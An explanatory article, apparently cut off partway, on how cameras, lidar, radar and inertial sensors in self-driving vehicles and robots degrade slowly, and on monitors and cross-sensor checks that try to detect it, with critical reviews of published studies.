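# Gradual sensor degradation in self-driving vehicles, robots and drones

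## How sensors degrade and why a slow decline goes unnoticed

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and drones rely on sensors, which turn light, radio waves or motion into numbers. Software uses those numbers to work out where the machine is and what surrounds it. Sensor degradation is a lasting decline in the quality of a sensor's readings. When grit scratches a lens, a bracket sags or a laser grows dimmer, the readings become less accurate but keep arriving in the usual format and at the usual rate, and the machine may keep acting on them.

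Gradual sensor degradation matters in practice because vehicles stay in service for many years. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the average age of light vehicles on American roads at 12.1 years in 2021. It also cites a supplier that expects some of its long-range radars to last 10 years or 10,000 hours. With driver assistance, a human driver must supervise at all times and may catch an error, but an automated driving system operates without that supervision, so nobody may be watching the road.

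### What each sensor measures

A camera passively records the light that reaches it. Its images show colour, texture and the direction of each object, but software has to estimate distances from geometry. Lidar fires laser pulses, times their echoes and converts each delay into a distance (an echo from 100 metres away takes about two thirds of a microsecond), building up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves. The shift in the echo's frequency, the Doppler effect, also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Radar works better than the optical sensors in darkness and fog, but it locates objects less precisely. Its waves pass through plastic, so carmakers can hide it behind a bumper.

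An inertial sensor uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure how the machine itself speeds up and turns, without observing its surroundings. Software adds up these measurements to estimate speed, position and heading, so any constant error adds up too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a fixed amount *b*, the estimated position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate 18 metres out after one minute. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (Viktor, 2026), a systematic review of 65 studies, points out that inertial sensors accumulate drift whenever outside corrections are absent.

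All four sensor types depend on calibration, the stored numbers that turn raw readings into measurements. Some of these numbers describe the sensor itself, such as the focal length of a lens. Others describe where the sensor sits on the machine and which way it points. Drift is a slow change in the sensor's error that leaves the stored numbers inaccurate.

### What wears them down

Most surveys sort sensor faults by device or by consequence. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort them by cause, with the same five categories for camera, lidar and radar:

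| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Fading laser, worn scanning mechanism | Falling amplifier gain, dead antenna elements |
| Environment | Dirt, condensation, glare, fog | Mud or ice on the window, fog, light from other lidars | Deposits on the cover, stray echoes from structures |
| Calibration | Shifted focus, turned mount | Wrong distances, turned mount | Beam off its axis, drift with temperature |
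| Software inside the sensor | Faulty colour reconstruction, dropped frames | Lost data packets | Outdated lists of objects |
| Several causes together | Crack that lets in moisture, plus condensation | Unsteady scanner in fog | Heat-warped housing among reflecting structures |

The list shows which faults can occur but gives little information about how often they do. Possenti and colleagues derived the combinations in the last row theoretically, by pairing single faults. They also released software that simulates the faults in recorded driving data, but they have not calibrated its four severity levels against real worn sensors. Their work does not cover inertial sensors.

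To identify what degrades sensors in everyday service, Stowe and colleagues interviewed nine organisations in 2020 (four carmakers, four suppliers and a service association) and combined the answers with a literature review and their own engineering knowledge. Optical sensors suffer from soiling (dirt, film, water, ice or residue on a lens or cover) and from scratches, pitting and yellowing. Tree sap and road tar are hard to remove. Vapours from cabin plastics can also settle as a film on the inside of the windscreen, where the wipers do not reach, and the study's samples of artificial wear included an "offgas" coating. Lidar light passes through a dirty cover twice, once going out and once coming back, so a film that lets through 80 per cent of the light leaves only 64 per cent of the echo.

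Radar often degrades behind a bumper that looks clean and freshly painted to the owner. Dirt collects between the sensor and the bumper, the plastic absorbs moisture, or a repair shop adds a coat of paint or a patch of filler over wire mesh.

Sensors can also move out of position as their mounting brackets corrode, bumpers sag with age or minor collisions push them. Guidance from the motoring organisation AAA, which Stowe and colleagues summarise, lists ordinary workshop jobs that can make recalibration necessary: a new windscreen, a suspension repair, a wheel alignment or a change of tyre size. According to *Overview of Radar Alignment Methods and Analysis of Radar Misalignment's Impact* (Burza, 2024), every radar sits at a slightly wrong angle from the start, and software has to estimate the error and compensate for it.

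Heat and age degrade sensors from the inside. Temperature changes shift the calibration of lidars and radars, and when the thermal paste in a lidar deteriorates, the device runs hotter, its laser loses power and its readings become noisier. Such losses can come in small steps. In the formula that Possenti and colleagues use for antenna arrays, losing a fraction *f* of the elements reduces the gain by −20 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels, which is about 0.9 decibels when a tenth of the elements have failed and 6 decibels when half have.

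### Lasting, passing and sudden impairment

Fog and glare temporarily spoil the readings of a sound sensor. A film on the lens is lasting degradation because it stays until someone removes it. In a sudden failure, such as a crashed device driver, the data suddenly stop, freeze or turn to nonsense, and a simple check for missing or repeated frames will usually detect it. People often discuss all of these together, and sorting them by cause does not separate temporary conditions from lasting degradation, since mud and fog both count as environmental. Some cases also fit more than one category. A kerb strike that bends a bracket is sudden, but the resulting misalignment is as lasting and as hard to notice as one that took two years to develop.

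The distinction between lasting and passing impairment matters when interpreting the evidence, because the same monitors can react to both. Software that measures lost contrast will react to both fog and a greasy lens. Viktor makes the same point about lidar, where few echoes may result from a dark object, a long distance, rain, a partly blocked window or ageing hardware. The right response depends on the cause, since a vehicle can slow down and wait for fog to clear, but a greasy lens stays greasy until it is cleaned.

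Most public test data for difficult conditions cover weather, and Possenti and colleagues observe that most diagnostic models learn from such data. Good results in fog are therefore some evidence that a monitor would also detect a dirty lens, but hardly any that it would detect a camera pointing the wrong way, because the image itself has no defects.

### A camera turned by one degree

Suppose a forward camera's mount works loose and the camera turns sideways by 1 degree, but the software still uses the calibration for a camera facing straight ahead. The software then misplaces an object at distance *d* by *d* × tan 1°. At 100 metres, the error is about 1.75 metres, half the width of a typical lane. A car in the next lane can appear partly in the vehicle's path, and a car directly ahead can appear partly out of it.

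When a camera turns by about one degree on its mount, the sharpness, brightness and contrast of its images don't change, but the scene shifts within the frame. For a camera like the one that took Possenti and colleagues' example images, which has an 81-degree field of view across 2,448 pixels, the shift is roughly 25 pixels, about a hundredth of the image width. If the camera's bracket has fixing points 10 centimetres apart, moving one end by less than 2 millimetres is enough to cause this.

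When a camera has turned out of alignment, part of the error can cancel out if the software locates both the lane markings and the car ahead in the same image, because the two shift together. The error causes problems when the software combines the image with data that has not shifted, such as radar readings, a map or the vehicle's predicted path.

Rotation is the main worry because the error it causes grows with distance. *RoboCulture* (2025), which describes a laboratory robot, derives an upper bound for the error of a camera that guides a robot arm. The first of its two terms, for a camera turned by an angle θ, is 2 sin(θ/2) times the distance to the object. The second is the distance the camera has shifted, regardless of how far away the object is. A camera that slides 5 millimetres misplaces everything by 5 millimetres, which hardly matters on a road. Even at half a metre, a rotation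 of 1 degree causes an error of nearly 9 millimetres, which is a lot for an arm that has to pick up a pipette tip.

Much smaller angles matter for heavy trucks, which need long stopping distances. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Xia, Fadadu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the self-driving company Aurora, calculates that 5 milliradians, less than a third of a degree, produces an error of 2.25 metres at a range of 450 metres. That is enough to make another vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane. The paper treats shifts of a few millimetres as negligible. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a dataset recorded with six-camera devices for training robots, cites earlier work that drift in the field is mostly rotation. It therefore re-estimates the cameras' angles for every recording session but keeps the factory values for their positions.

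Passenger cars are also sensitive to such angles. I-CAR's *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017), a notice for the collision-repair trade, reports a finding by the US insurers' research institute IIHS that a camera bracket misaligned by only 1 degree could cause problems with the driver-assistance functions on a Honda with a replacement windscreen.

### Hidden failure, and what a remedy has to do

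Reliability engineers call a failure hidden when nobody notices it in normal operation and it matters only once someone needs the failed function. A misaligned sensor in an automatic emergency braking system can be a hidden failure, because a driver may go years without needing the system and see no sign of the fault in that time.

The vehicle may not detect the decline either. Stowe and colleagues, again following AAA, explain that a car may show no warning when its sensors work but are out of calibration. Possenti and colleagues call gradual drift "particularly insidious" because the system keeps operating while its sensors' readings agree less and less, and each sensor "still appears healthy". An alarm designed to detect sudden jumps will miss a change spread over months. Sensor fusion, which merges the readings of several sensors into one picture, can also hide the loss by giving a weak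 sensor less weight, until the stronger sensors fail or are not enough on their own.

Dealing with a decline takes three steps: detecting it, judging whether it matters for the task, and responding. A delivery robot moving at walking pace can tolerate a loss of long-range vision that may be unacceptable for a truck on a motorway. Responses range from cleaning the lens to restricting speed or switching off functions. When the machine can no longer work safely, the last resort is to enter a safe state, usually a controlled stop. Xia and colleagues mention slowing down and stopping on the shoulder. For a misaligned radar, Burza recommends correcting the angle in software, or alerting the rest of the system if the misalignment is too large to correct.

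Automatic correction can make a misalignment worse. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) reports a test on recorded driving data with an artificial misalignment of 1.25 degrees between camera and lidar. The correction method increased the misalignment to 6.24 degrees when it used edge points from the lidar data, and to 8.14 degrees when it used randomly chosen points. One poor result doesn't rule out every such method, but it shows why a machine should check a correction before relying on it. There is less research on responding to degradation than on detecting it. Viktor found the strongest direct evidence on how well perception works under controlled degradation, and only partial experimental support for restricting operation or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

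### Who should notice?

There are four main approaches to detecting a slow decline. Researchers who build image-quality monitors, and developers of systems that rely mainly on cameras, favor using the machine's own software. Dirt and blur leave traces in the image that a program can learn to find. This is the simplest form of self-monitoring, and it needs no extra hardware.

Specialists in sensor fusion recommend checking sensors against one another. The machine compares a sensor's readings with the values predicted by a model or another sensor, and a growing difference, or residual, suggests a fault. Xia and colleagues train a network to estimate the angle between camera and lidar in this way, and Possenti and colleagues recommend such comparisons for calibration faults in particular. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* even treats fusion as a precondition for higher levels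 of automation. The approach assumes that the sensors fail independently, but Viktor warns that they may share a processor, a power supply or a calibration chain. This makes them vulnerable to common-cause failure, where one cause disables several sensors together.

Makers of industrial safety equipment rely on certified hardware that tests itself and stops the machine when a test fails. They measure success by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect.

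The fourth answer relies on drivers, repair shops, inspectors and fleet operators. AAA advises owners to stop using an assistance function after a collision or a windscreen replacement until a professional has inspected the vehicle. Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that their systems only assist the driver, who remains responsible for safe operation.

These camps disagree on a few questions of fact. One is whether drift can be detected, given that healthy readings also vary with temperature, load and road surface. Another is how much a given amount of wear matters, since the effects in track tests by Stowe and colleagues ranged from none to a complete shutdown of the function. A third is lead time, the time between a warning and unsafe performance, which is central to the US investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility. The last is whether rules can require any of this,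 because a regulator would need a limit for acceptable wear and a repeatable test for it, and both are hard to write while measurements of real, worn sensors are scarce.

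## Software that judges the quality of its own camera images

The main argument for letting a driving program judge its camera images is that it already processes every frame. If mud covers a quarter of the image, the computer receives the evidence within a fraction of a second, whereas a mechanic may look at the lens once a year. Software can also apply a more useful standard than a mechanic can, because it can check how well objects show up in the images. A lens that looks dirty may still give images in which every pedestrian stands out, while one that looks clean may blur the corner where a cyclist is about to appear.

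The method needs no new hardware and little computing power. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) added a dirt detector to a network that already recognised objects, so that both tasks shared the layers that extract features from the image. Because such software can locate the dirt, the car can keep using the clean part of the picture, give less weight to the rest and wash the lens. However, the SoilingNet team, at the car-parts supplier Valeo, found it tedious to collect training images of dirty lenses and very expensive to label them. A carmaker with a large fleet can collect images more easily, since its customers drive through slush and road salt every winter, but somebody still has to label them. A later section examines Tesla's own degradation detection system.

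### Hand-made image statistics

The oldest method computes a few numbers from each picture and compares them with limits an engineer chose. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) tested this on a camera for farm machinery, using the histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness. A covered lens pushes the histogram outside its expected range, and the machine can then stop and call an operator. The experiments also used a white square with a black cross, placed in the lower part of the camera's view. The mark should always be visible, so if the software can't find it, something is wrong with the lens or the software.

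*A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation* (Bauer, 2023) presents a fuller set of statistics for cars. For each pixel of a greyscale image, the program computes the average brightness μ of a small neighbourhood and the spread of brightness σ, which measures local contrast. It subtracts μ from the pixel's own brightness *I*, giving a value close to zero in blurred or muddy regions. It measures edges with a Laplacian filter, which adds up the second derivatives of brightness in the two directions. It also computes a normalised brightness, (*I* − μ)/(σ + *e*), where the constant *e* prevents division by zero. In undistorted pictures these normalised values follow a typical distribution, and blur, noise or heavy compression changes its shape. Finally, the program multiplies neighbouring normalised values together.

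The means and variances of all these quantities come to 20 numbers per image. A support vector machine, a classical algorithm that learns a boundary between groups of points, uses them to sort the images into clean and soiled. It classified between 95.5 and 99.75 per cent of the test images correctly on four data sets, one of which had only 531 training images. Bauer also compared this method with SoilingNet. When both were trained only on front and rear cameras but tested on all cameras, Bauer's method scored 91.8 per cent and SoilingNet 84.0. When the training data also included side cameras, SoilingNet was slightly ahead, at 99.9 per cent against 98.7. The simple statistics apparently depend less on what the scene looks like.

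Software can also use the vehicle's motion, because the scene moves across the image while a scratch stays on the same pixels. Bauer describes an earlier method that compares each pixel across several frames to find raindrops, dirt and scratches. It suits some kinds of soiling better than others. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) points out that mud dries and stays in place, but water and foam move. The car's bonnet also stays still in the image, so the program has to ignore it.

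Hand-made rules can be very narrow. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes an alarm for fixed surveillance cameras. In the main tests, it reported a covered lens only when edge strength fell below 45 per cent of its recent normal value, average brightness shifted by 20 to 45 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and the new average lay between 60 and 120. On real video, the alarm caught two thirds of the faults it was designed for and 1.6 per cent of the others. It hardly ever reacted to a turned camera. It gave no false alarms in 9.09 hours of fault-free recordings, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of one every three hours.

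For gradual degradation, the bigger weakness of this design is that it compares each frame with the average of the most recent frames that caused no alarm (12 in the main tests). This works well for detecting a hand over the lens. But a film that thickens over months never makes a frame noticeably different from the 12 before it, so every frame counts as clean and the reference average degrades along with the lens. Storing the values from when the camera was new would avoid this, but the program would then have to distinguish wear from the effects of night, winter and unfamiliar roads. The statistical drift tests in a later section are meant to do that.

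### Networks that label each region

From 2019 onwards, researchers trained neural networks to find the dirt directly. People outlined the soiling in thousands of pictures, and the networks learned to reproduce their labels. SoilingNet divided the image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and marked each as clean, opaque (nothing visible behind the dirt) or transparent (blurred, but with colours still recognisable). It found about 99 per cent of the soiled tiles, but only 59 to 71 per cent of the tiles it marked as soiled were actually soiled, depending on the camera. Uřičář and colleagues wanted fewer false positives because every unnecessary wash uses water from a tank that somebody has to refill. They also noticed that the network often mistook motion blur at high speed for transparent soiling.

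Giving each tile of a camera image a single label can mislead. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that scores 47 per cent clean, 35 per cent opaque, 13 per cent semi-transparent and 5 per cent transparent. The tile is labelled "clean" because that is the highest single score, although the three kinds of soiling add up to 53 per cent. The paper's network instead estimates what share of each tile each kind of soiling covers.

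NVIDIA's ClearSightNet, another first-generation system, classified impaired parts of the image as blocked or reduced in visibility and gave the percentage of the image affected. Bajpayee's *Helping Cameras See Clearly with AI* lists what a car could do with that percentage: refuse to engage automated driving, ask the driver to clean the lens or windscreen, or lower its confidence in camera data. The network took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per frame on NVIDIA's in-car computer.

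The results of Das and colleagues show that such networks struggle with transparent soiling. Their network correctly labelled 91 per cent of clean tiles and 89 per cent of opaque tiles, but only 58 per cent of transparent ones, and just 24 per cent of transparent ones on the left-hand camera. A thin film or a yellowing cover would presumably start out in the transparent class. The network called fewer than 2 per cent of transparent tiles clean, but it often misjudged the severity of the soiling, which a car needs to know to decide whether the dirt matters. It also marked about 9 per cent of clean tiles as soiled, often because of clouds or sun glare.

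More recent networks label every pixel. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared nine designs on WoodScape, Valeo's public data set, and the best reached 94.0 per cent accuracy. They also found serious faults in the data. The pictures came in runs of seven or eight nearly identical frames, and Valeo had split these runs between its training and test images, so a network could be tested on almost the same picture it had trained on. Of the 5,000 public images, 685 had plainly wrong labels, and nearly 1,900 more had vague or inconsistent ones. Beránek and colleagues kept the runs together in their own test but used the original labels, so their 94 per cent partly measures agreement with doubtful labels. Bauer's 98.7 per cent comes from the same soiled images and may be too high if that test also split the runs.

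Developers also use artificially soiled images because real ones are scarce. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) cites DirtyGAN, a generator of such images that raised detection accuracy by 18 per cent. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt at three strengths to ordinary driving images. It also adds scratches, which are closer to lasting wear. But people can only outline soiling that they notice. An even haze that has gradually covered the whole lens is hard to outline, so the labelled data probably contain little of it.

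### When confidence stays high

A perception network assigns a confidence value to each object it detects. If these values fall over weeks on familiar roads, the camera may be at fault. Tracking them takes almost no extra computation. The main objection is that a network can assign high confidence to wrong detections when images differ from those it trained on, so its confidence could stay high as the lens gets worse.

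Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested whether five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, become less confident as fog makes them less accurate. They added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs, reducing visibility in eight steps from 250 metres to just under 2 metres, and asked the models to choose among four names for an object in a red box. In the thickest fog, four of the models were right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, but their average confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84. Visibility had to fall at least 6.2 times further to lower their confidence than to lower their accuracy. The fifth model was unsure throughout, and its confidence did follow its accuracy.

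The models did much better when the list of answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They started choosing it slightly before their accuracy collapsed, so the networks contained information about visibility that their confidence values didn't reflect. These were general-purpose models in artificial fog, so the numbers don't apply to a driving network with a greasy lens.

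In the tests in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the confidence of the fast YOLO object detectors matched their accuracy well in all weather conditions, but for Faster R-CNN, an older design, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Rescaling the confidence values afterwards helps only to a limited extent, because it redistributes the probabilities but can't add information that the network never had (*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, 2026). It also doesn't improve the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which rescaling repaired the confidence values in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

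Defenders of self-monitoring reply that the monitor does not have to depend on the driving network's confidence, because developers can train it separately. Das and colleagues had already partly done this. They first trained their network to recognise objects, then froze the shared layers and trained the part that detects dirt.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) damaged pairs of different clean pictures with the same mixture of blur, noise or compression. They trained a small extra network to give both pictures in a pair similar codes, and to give pictures with different damage different codes. The network learned to ignore what a picture shows and to represent how it is damaged. The average code of clean pictures serves as the reference, and the further a new picture's code lies from it, the worse the picture's condition. The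 object detector stays unchanged. Keeping the extra network separate makes sense because a good detector learns to disregard the blur and noise that the extra network has to detect.

Becker and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it ranked a damaged picture as worse than a clean one, where 50 per cent is guessing. Signals from the detectors' own uncertainty scored 49 to 55 per cent for the mildest damage and at best 78 per cent for the most severe. One reason for the low scores is that a badly damaged picture may yield no detections, which leaves no uncertainty to measure. The separate monitor scored 84 to 89 per cent for mild damage and 96 to 97 per cent for severe damage. In real bad weather it scored only 64 to 91 per cent, or 72 to 97 per cent when its training had included artificial weather.

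The reply therefore only partly answers the objection to confidence. The monitor is a trained network too, and it did worse on real weather than on artificial damage. A camera with different characteristics may need a new alarm threshold. The monitor also measures how far an image is from normal, not whether the detector will miss something in it. The artificial fog in the tests may also have been mild. Fauzan and Surya calculated that the five standard fog levels, from the family of corruptions that Becker and colleagues used, correspond to 55 to 110 metres of visibility, which hardly reduced the accuracy of their own models.

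### The camera-health study of May 2026

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, went further and asked whether a monitor can give a warning before the object detector fails. Despite the title, the monitor makes no use of the detector's uncertainty. It is a separate network that looks at one frame at a time and estimates the severity *s* of twelve types of degradation, each from 0 to 1. A formula combines the estimates into a health score:

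*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*a*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*a*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*a*₁₂

The exponents *a* reflect how dangerous Aher judged each type to be. Because the formula multiplies its terms, one severe problem can pull down the whole score. Lens occlusion at severity 0.3 reduces *H* to 0.52, in the range that Aher calls critical (below 0.6), while compression at the same severity leaves it at 0.76.

For training, Aher artificially added the degradations to pictures from KITTI, a well-known set of driving images. In the test, each type of degradation increased in steps of 0.1. The software gave a warning when *H* fell below 0.8, and failure was defined as a one-fifth drop in the accuracy of YOLOv8, a standard detector. Lead time is the distance between the warning and the failure.

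| Degradation | Exponent | Lead time (severity units) | Correlation of score with detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or haze | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Defocus blur | 1.54 | Detector did not fail | −0.91 |
| Glare | 1.65 | Detector did not fail | 0.89 |
| Dark image corners | 0.77 | Detector did not fail | 0.75 |
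| Sensor noise | 1.05 | Detector did not fail | 0.73 |
| Wrong exposure | 0.95 | Detector did not fail | 0.90 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The lead time averaged 0.47 over the seven types that made the detector fail. YOLOv8's own confidence followed accuracy fairly closely but gave no advance warning. The monitor also recognised real fog, rain and snow with 84.2 per cent balanced accuracy, without having trained on any of those pictures.

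These lead times are in units of severity, not time. A splash of mud can raise severity from 0 to 1 at once, while a film of grime may take a year, so a lead of 0.5 could be no time or several months. Motion blur had the shortest lead time, a single step of the test.

The warnings are also less selective than the average suggests. The alarm went off for all twelve types, including the five that never made the detector fail. This is largely due to the formula, which puts *H* below 0.8 at a severity of 0.11 for lens occlusion and 0.25 for compression, regardless of how the detector performs. The longest lead time, 0.90 for compression, is suspicious. Severity ends at 1, so the warning must have come at 0.1 or earlier, where the formula gives an *H* of 0.92, still above 0.8. Aher's average error of 0.064 measures how well the network reproduces the formula, not whether the formula predicts danger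 correctly.

Lens occlusion, the type closest to ordinary dirt, has a correlation of only 0.25. According to Aher, this is because a blob on the lens lowers the health score sharply but hurts the detector only if it covers an object. For defocus blur the correlation is negative, meaning the detector tended to do better when the score was lower. Four of the twelve types (occlusion, defocus, dark corners and noise) could plausibly come from lasting damage. Of these, only occlusion made the detector fail, so the evidence for early warning of lasting degradation is limited to one artificial fault with a weak correlation. Aher lists lens misalignment, dead pixels and long-term ageing among the faults that the monitor doesn't cover.

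### Virginia Tech's 70 per cent

Software can judge other sensors in a similar way. *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (Darab and Witcher, 2023) describes a project led by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that covered lidar, radar and satellite positioning but not cameras. The team rebuilt 100 real driving events, mostly crashes and near-crashes, in a simulator and varied them to get 1,155. They then altered the simulated readings based on how real sensors had behaved in rain on a test track.

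The detection algorithm converted each signal into a scalogram, a picture of how strongly each frequency is present at each moment. An image-recognition network then classified each picture as ordinary background noise or noise from degradation. It was right for 70.37 per cent of the pictures held back from training. Random guessing would be right for about 50 per cent, since each event appeared once in each class.

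That figure therefore describes a sorting task with simulated signals and does not show how many worn sensors a car on the road would detect. The main disturbance was rain, which is temporary, unlike sensor wear. Splitting the data at random could also have put variants of the same event in both the training and test sets, which tends to inflate the result. The sample also seems to have been small. Darab and Witcher describe 20 passes through the training data in 280 steps of ten pictures, which implies about 140 training pictures and, with their 80/20 split, about 35 test pictures. The margin of error would then be roughly 15 percentage points either way.

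*ADS Sensor Degradation Testing, Modeling, and Detection* (Huggins, 2022) attributes many of the errors to the algorithm having only two possible answers, while the rain varied continuously from none to a tropical storm. As a result, it often classified light rain as no rain. A slowly failing sensor would cause the same difficulty for most of its decline. The team also played back 44 events moment by moment to see how quickly the algorithm reacted. The algorithm did so poorly that they didn't test the remaining events and concluded that it was not accurate enough for use in vehicles.

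### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can raise mostly false alarms, because badly degraded cameras are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 drives (0.5 per cent) begin with a camera degraded enough to matter. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of the others. It raises 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones (2 per cent of 9,950), so only about 18 per cent of its alarms are real.

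This effect doesn't show up in published test results, because researchers include so many images from dirty lenses in their test sets. Soiling appeared in 52 per cent of SoilingNet's evaluation images. The share of alarms that are real rises when degraded cameras are more common. On a muddy building site where 5 per cent of drives begin with a degraded camera, about 70 per cent of the same hypothetical detector's alarms would be real.

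A driver will probably ignore a warning after several false ones, and a driverless taxi that stops for a false alarm blocks the road and loses fares. Makers therefore have good reason to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a stricter setting of the invented detector catches 70 per cent of the degraded cameras with 0.2 per cent false alarms. It raises 35 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so almost two thirds are now real, but it misses 15 degraded cameras instead of 5. It will mostly miss mild degradation, and gradual degradation is mild for most of its course. Becker and colleagues prioritise limiting false alarms by setting the threshold according to the false alarm rate that the operator will accept on clean images.

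A less drastic remedy is to raise an alarm only when the evidence persists. A half-hour drive at 30 frames per second contains 54,000 frames, so an alarm that is wrong on one frame in 10,000 would go off falsely about five times. Dirt stays in place, so a program can wait for several minutes of agreement and discard most momentary errors. Aher suggests using sequences of frames for this purpose. Waiting doesn't help against errors that last as long as the dirt would, such as those caused by an overcast sky on a long motorway journey.

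The number of false alarms a maker can accept depends on what the alarm triggers. A needless stop on a motorway can be dangerous, but a needless wash only wastes a little water, so a car could wash its lens on weak evidence and compare the images before and after. If the picture improves, the lens was dirty. Otherwise, the cause may be the weather, a scratch or an error in the monitoring software, and one camera's images may not be enough to tell which.

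## Sensors that check one another

A second sensor can help explain some problems that are ambiguous from a camera's images alone. If the picture turns hazy while the lidar still receives strong echoes from distant buildings, the cause is probably a dirty lens rather than fog. Comparing the two sensors can also reveal faults that leave the image clear, such as a camera that has turned by one degree on its mount.

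### The dispute over camera-only cars

Most robotaxi developers use several kinds of sensor. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, combines 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and Zoox adds cameras that detect heat. The developers argue that sensors built on different physical principles fail in different circumstances. Darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, and a greasy film on a lens has no effect on a radar behind the bumper. Where the fields of view overlap, the car can keep driving on the unaffected sensors, and disagreement between sensors is a sign that something is wrong.

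Tesla relies on cameras and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, asked at the time which to believe when radar and vision disagree. In August 2025 he argued that lidar and radar make driving less safe because such disagreements create ambiguity. The objection has some merit. A metal bridge can return a strong radar echo, and a car that brakes for it may be hit from behind. Each extra sensor also needs calibration and can wear out.

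*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which means finding out that something in the system is wrong, from fault identification, which means finding out which part is wrong. This dispute tends to confuse the two. A disagreement between a camera and a radar is enough to detect a fault but not to identify it, and Musk's question is about identification. Removing the radar eliminates that question, but it also removes a way to detect camera faults, since nothing then contradicts the camera when it is wrong.

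An alarm for sensor disagreement is less useful the more often healthy sensors disagree. A car that detects a conflict but can't tell which sensor caused it can still slow down, which is reasonable once a month but intolerable every ten minutes. The argument for using only cameras is therefore strongest against crude comparisons that raise many false alarms, and weakest where software can identify the faulty sensor.

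### Comparing overlapping camera views

Camera-only cars can also use cross-checks, because their cameras' views overlap. A point in one camera's image fixes a line of sight, which appears in a second camera's image as a line called the epipolar line. The object must appear on that line, whatever its distance. Software matches distinctive points in the two images, such as the corners of windows, and measures how far each match lies from its epipolar line. Matching errors scatter to both sides of the line, but if one camera has tilted, most of the matches are off in the same direction.

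For two cameras mounted side by side, this test detects some rotations much better than others. If a camera like the one in the earlier example tilts up or down by 1 degree, the matches move about 25 pixels off their lines. If it turns sideways, the matches in the middle of the picture slide along their lines, so the test detects little except towards the corners.

A sideways turn of one camera makes the measured distances wrong instead. Two cameras 30 centimetres apart see an object 50 metres ahead in directions that differ by 0.34 degrees. If one camera turns outwards by 1 degree, the software measures a difference of 1.34 degrees and places the object at 12.8 metres. If it turns inwards by the same amount, the calculated lines of sight diverge and never meet in front of the car. The software can detect this fault at once because the geometry is impossible, but it needs other evidence to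 detect the false distance of 12.8 metres, which is plausible.

### Projecting lidar points into the image

A lidar can supply that contradiction, because it measures distance directly. To compare the two sensors, software takes a lidar point with coordinates *X* and calculates where it should appear in the camera image:

*p* ∼ *K*(*RX* + *t*)

The stored rotation *R* and shift *t* convert the point from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's, and *K* contains the camera's focal length and image centre. The sign ∼ means the result must still be divided by its depth to give a pixel position.

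If the calibration is right, lidar points from a pedestrian land on the pedestrian in the camera image. If the camera has turned by 1 degree, they land 25 pixels to one side. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is only about 14 pixels wide, so the points miss completely. A program can detect this without recognising the pedestrian. It finds places where the lidar distance jumps, which usually mark the edge of an object, and checks whether the image has an edge there too. It then tries slightly different rotations. If one consistently fits better than the stored rotation, a sensor has probably moved.

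An empty road or a blank wall has few edges, so the program has to collect evidence over many scenes. Any such comparison, including the one that Xia and colleagues' network makes, measures only the angle between the camera and the lidar, so it doesn't show which one moved. If both sit on the same roof frame and the frame tilts, the comparison doesn't detect the tilt because the angle between them stays the same.

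### Fusion that gives less weight to a doubtful sensor

Software can rely less on whichever sensor seems worse instead of raising an alarm. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that does this separately for each part of the camera image and the lidar scan. A drop of water spoils only a patch of the image, so ignoring the whole camera would also mean losing any traffic light in the clean part.

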